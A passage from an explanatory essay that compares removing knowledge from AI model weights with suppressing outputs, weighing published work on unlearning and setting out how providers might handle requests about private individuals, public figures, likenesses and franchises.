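Another option is to leave the weights alone. Belieni and colleagues describe a system called CURaTE, which stores each request and refuses queries that resemble it. The model's general ability doesn't decline, but mistaken refusals can add up. To use invented numbers again, if 10,000 stored requests each wrongly blocked one query in 100 million, the system would wrongly refuse 100 queries per million.

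### The case for suppressing famous subjects

Bogen and colleagues argue that removal often doesn't achieve what people want. As their Spiderman example showed, nobody can identify exactly which data taught a model about a famous character.

Removing the obvious data doesn't guarantee that the output will disappear, either. Bogen and colleagues show this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The model can draw Mickey Mouse even though its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of him. The data did include people's own photographs from places such as Disney World. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) also got CommonCanvas to draw SpongeBob SquarePants.

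Bogen and colleagues conclude that suppression is often what the people involved want, and that courts and regulators should expect reasonable efforts instead of perfect results. This conclusion fits famous subjects well. A studio loses business because users generate pictures of its hero, rather than because the weights contain the hero's name. Most information about a politician is public anyway, so a chatbot with web search could find it again after it was removed from the model.

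Suppression is also easier to adapt when circumstances change. For example, a studio that objects to pictures of its characters this year may license them next year, or a private citizen may run for office.

Alkhatib and colleagues go further and propose defining unlearning by a model's outputs instead of its resemblance to a retrained model. In its simplest form, their definition requires:

$$P_{\text{retain}}(\text{correct}) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{and} \quad P_{\text{forget}}(\text{correct}) \le 1-\beta$$

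With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.99$, the model must answer at least 95% of the retained questions correctly and at most 1% of the questions about the target. A provider can meet this standard by changing the weights, filtering answers or doing both, and outsiders can check the claim without retraining a model. If testers asked roughly 300 randomly chosen questions about the target and got no correct answers, they could be 95% confident that the model would answer fewer than 1% of such questions correctly.

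The guarantee holds only if real questions resemble the test questions. A provider has plenty of real queries about a celebrity to sample from, but it may have none about a private individual. Somebody trying to extract an address also won't ask typical questions. Even at a true rate of 1%, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Alkhatib and colleagues acknowledge that deliberate probing can break the guarantee, and suggest statistical methods that allow for changes in the questions people ask. They also want separate research on preventing people from recovering training data from the weights.

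### The case against relying on suppression

Suppressed knowledge can come back. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) cites experiments in which apparently forgotten information returned after a little more fine-tuning, or after developers compressed the weights to save memory. A company might do either without meaning to recover the information.

However, many of these experiments used methods designed to remove knowledge, so their results are a warning about current unlearning methods as well as about suppression. A provider could accept all the damage of an attempted removal and still only hide the knowledge.

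Suppression also can't settle every complaint. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that hiding outputs may be irrelevant if someone objects that a company used their data without consent. The same applies to a studio that objects to unpaid training. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a model trained on unauthorised solutions to mathematics problems. If the model stops reproducing the solutions but still solves similar problems because of them, the company keeps the benefit. Similarly, a model that refuses to name a studio's characters may still write better dialogue because it learned from the studio's scripts.

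Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "machine unlearning" for making a model nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely defined set of data. They point out that a request to forget Stephen King doesn't define such a set, because it could cover his biography, his novels, quotations or film adaptations. In their view, someone has to make a policy decision about what the model may say.

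This largely supports Bogen and colleagues on celebrities. Yoon and colleagues want to keep the retrained model as the standard, so they disagree more sharply with Alkhatib and colleagues. That standard makes more sense for a private individual whose details appear on ten known web pages, because the provider can list the pages, leave them out of the next training run and say exactly what it has done.

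Bogen and colleagues also predicted in 2024 that technical solutions were unlikely to improve much soon. The gap between NPO and FIT after 300 requests is partial evidence against that prediction because it shows progress in limiting damage, but it does not prove that the erased information is gone.

### Should a private individual get both?

Suppression and removal can make up for each other's failures. Suppose a filter misses 10% of attempts to get an address, and the model still produces the address in 10% of attempts after an imperfect removal. If these failures are independent, both protections fail only 1% of the time. In practice, they may fail together more often, because an unusual prompt could defeat both.

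The main argument against using both a filter and weight changes is that changing the weights for everyone who requests removal could make the model worse for all its users. Changing the weights also adds little protection to a good filter if the weights stay on the provider's own computers and only a few curious people are likely to ask about the person or property.

A filter is also quicker, so the provider should add one immediately. The provider can then exclude the data from the next model without changing the current one. Removing the data from the current weights makes sense when the provider plans to release them, or when a leak could put someone in danger. The provider should make these removals in batches and test whether it can still recover the information.

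The filter has to store something about the address, which the person may not like. The provider can reduce the privacy risk by storing a hash, a code calculated from the text, instead of the address itself. A simple hash works only on exact matches, so the filter would miss an address written in a different format. A general rule against giving out home addresses doesn't require the provider to keep a list of them.

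### Six cases

The table shows how these considerations apply to different people and properties when the provider has accepted the request or wants to act on its own initiative.

| Case | In a hosted product | Before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| A private individual's address | Suppress now and exclude from the next model | Remove, then try to recover it |
| A person briefly in the news | Suppress the link between the name and the event | Remove the link if the claim is strong |
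| A public figure's whole identity | Suppress only specific harmful outputs | Leave in place |
| One private fact about a public figure | Suppress | Remove, then check other facts about the person |
| A public figure's likeness | Restrict depictions, including those made from uploaded photographs | Break the link between the name and the face |
| A franchise | Suppress copied text and pictures | Exclude from training or confine to separate weights |

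A person briefly in the news falls between a private individual and a public figure. One example is a lorry driver who was named in newspapers after a fatal crash and later acquitted. People have good reason to ask about the crash, so the provider should keep the model's knowledge of it and target only its connection with the driver. The provider has to block that connection in both directions, because a user could ask either what the driver did or who was driving. NPO was much less effective on reversed questions in the GONE tests, so a provider that tested only one direction could overestimate its success. The driver's claim to removal may grow stronger as the years pass and fewer people have a reason to look up the name.

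The case for removal is weakest when the target is a public figure's whole identity, because the forget set is large, the person has many neighbours, and the public has a strong interest in the answers. Complete removal would also make the model lose facts about other people. If the complaint is about a false accusation or a leaked medical record, the provider can address that item without removing the rest.

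Removing one private fact about a public figure, such as a home address, can damage other facts about the same person that the provider wants to keep. The address itself has few links to other subjects, even when its owner is famous, but when Takahashi and colleagues edited a single fact in their small models, many other facts about the same person changed. If 0.5% of queries were about the celebrity and accuracy on them fell by 5 points, 250 answers per million would get worse. These figures are again invented, but they show how removing even an obscure fact could do wider damage, so suppression is safer in a hosted product.

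Changing the weights is more practical for a likeness. Developers can quickly break the link between a celebrity's name and face, and tests on similar faces found limited damage. This should be worth doing for an image generator that people can download. It won't stop someone from uploading a photograph, so a hosted product still needs a rule about depicting real people.

For a franchise, a provider can filter out copied passages and recognisable pictures while leaving the model able to discuss the plot. The filter will miss some material it should block and block some it shouldn't. Bogen and colleagues note that a technique that works for one picture of Mickey Mouse may not work for another, and that a broad block on Spiderman would also catch parodies and other superheroes in similar colours. If the owner objects to the training itself, or a court treats the weights as a copy, filtering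 won't be enough, and the developer would do better to act before training the next model.
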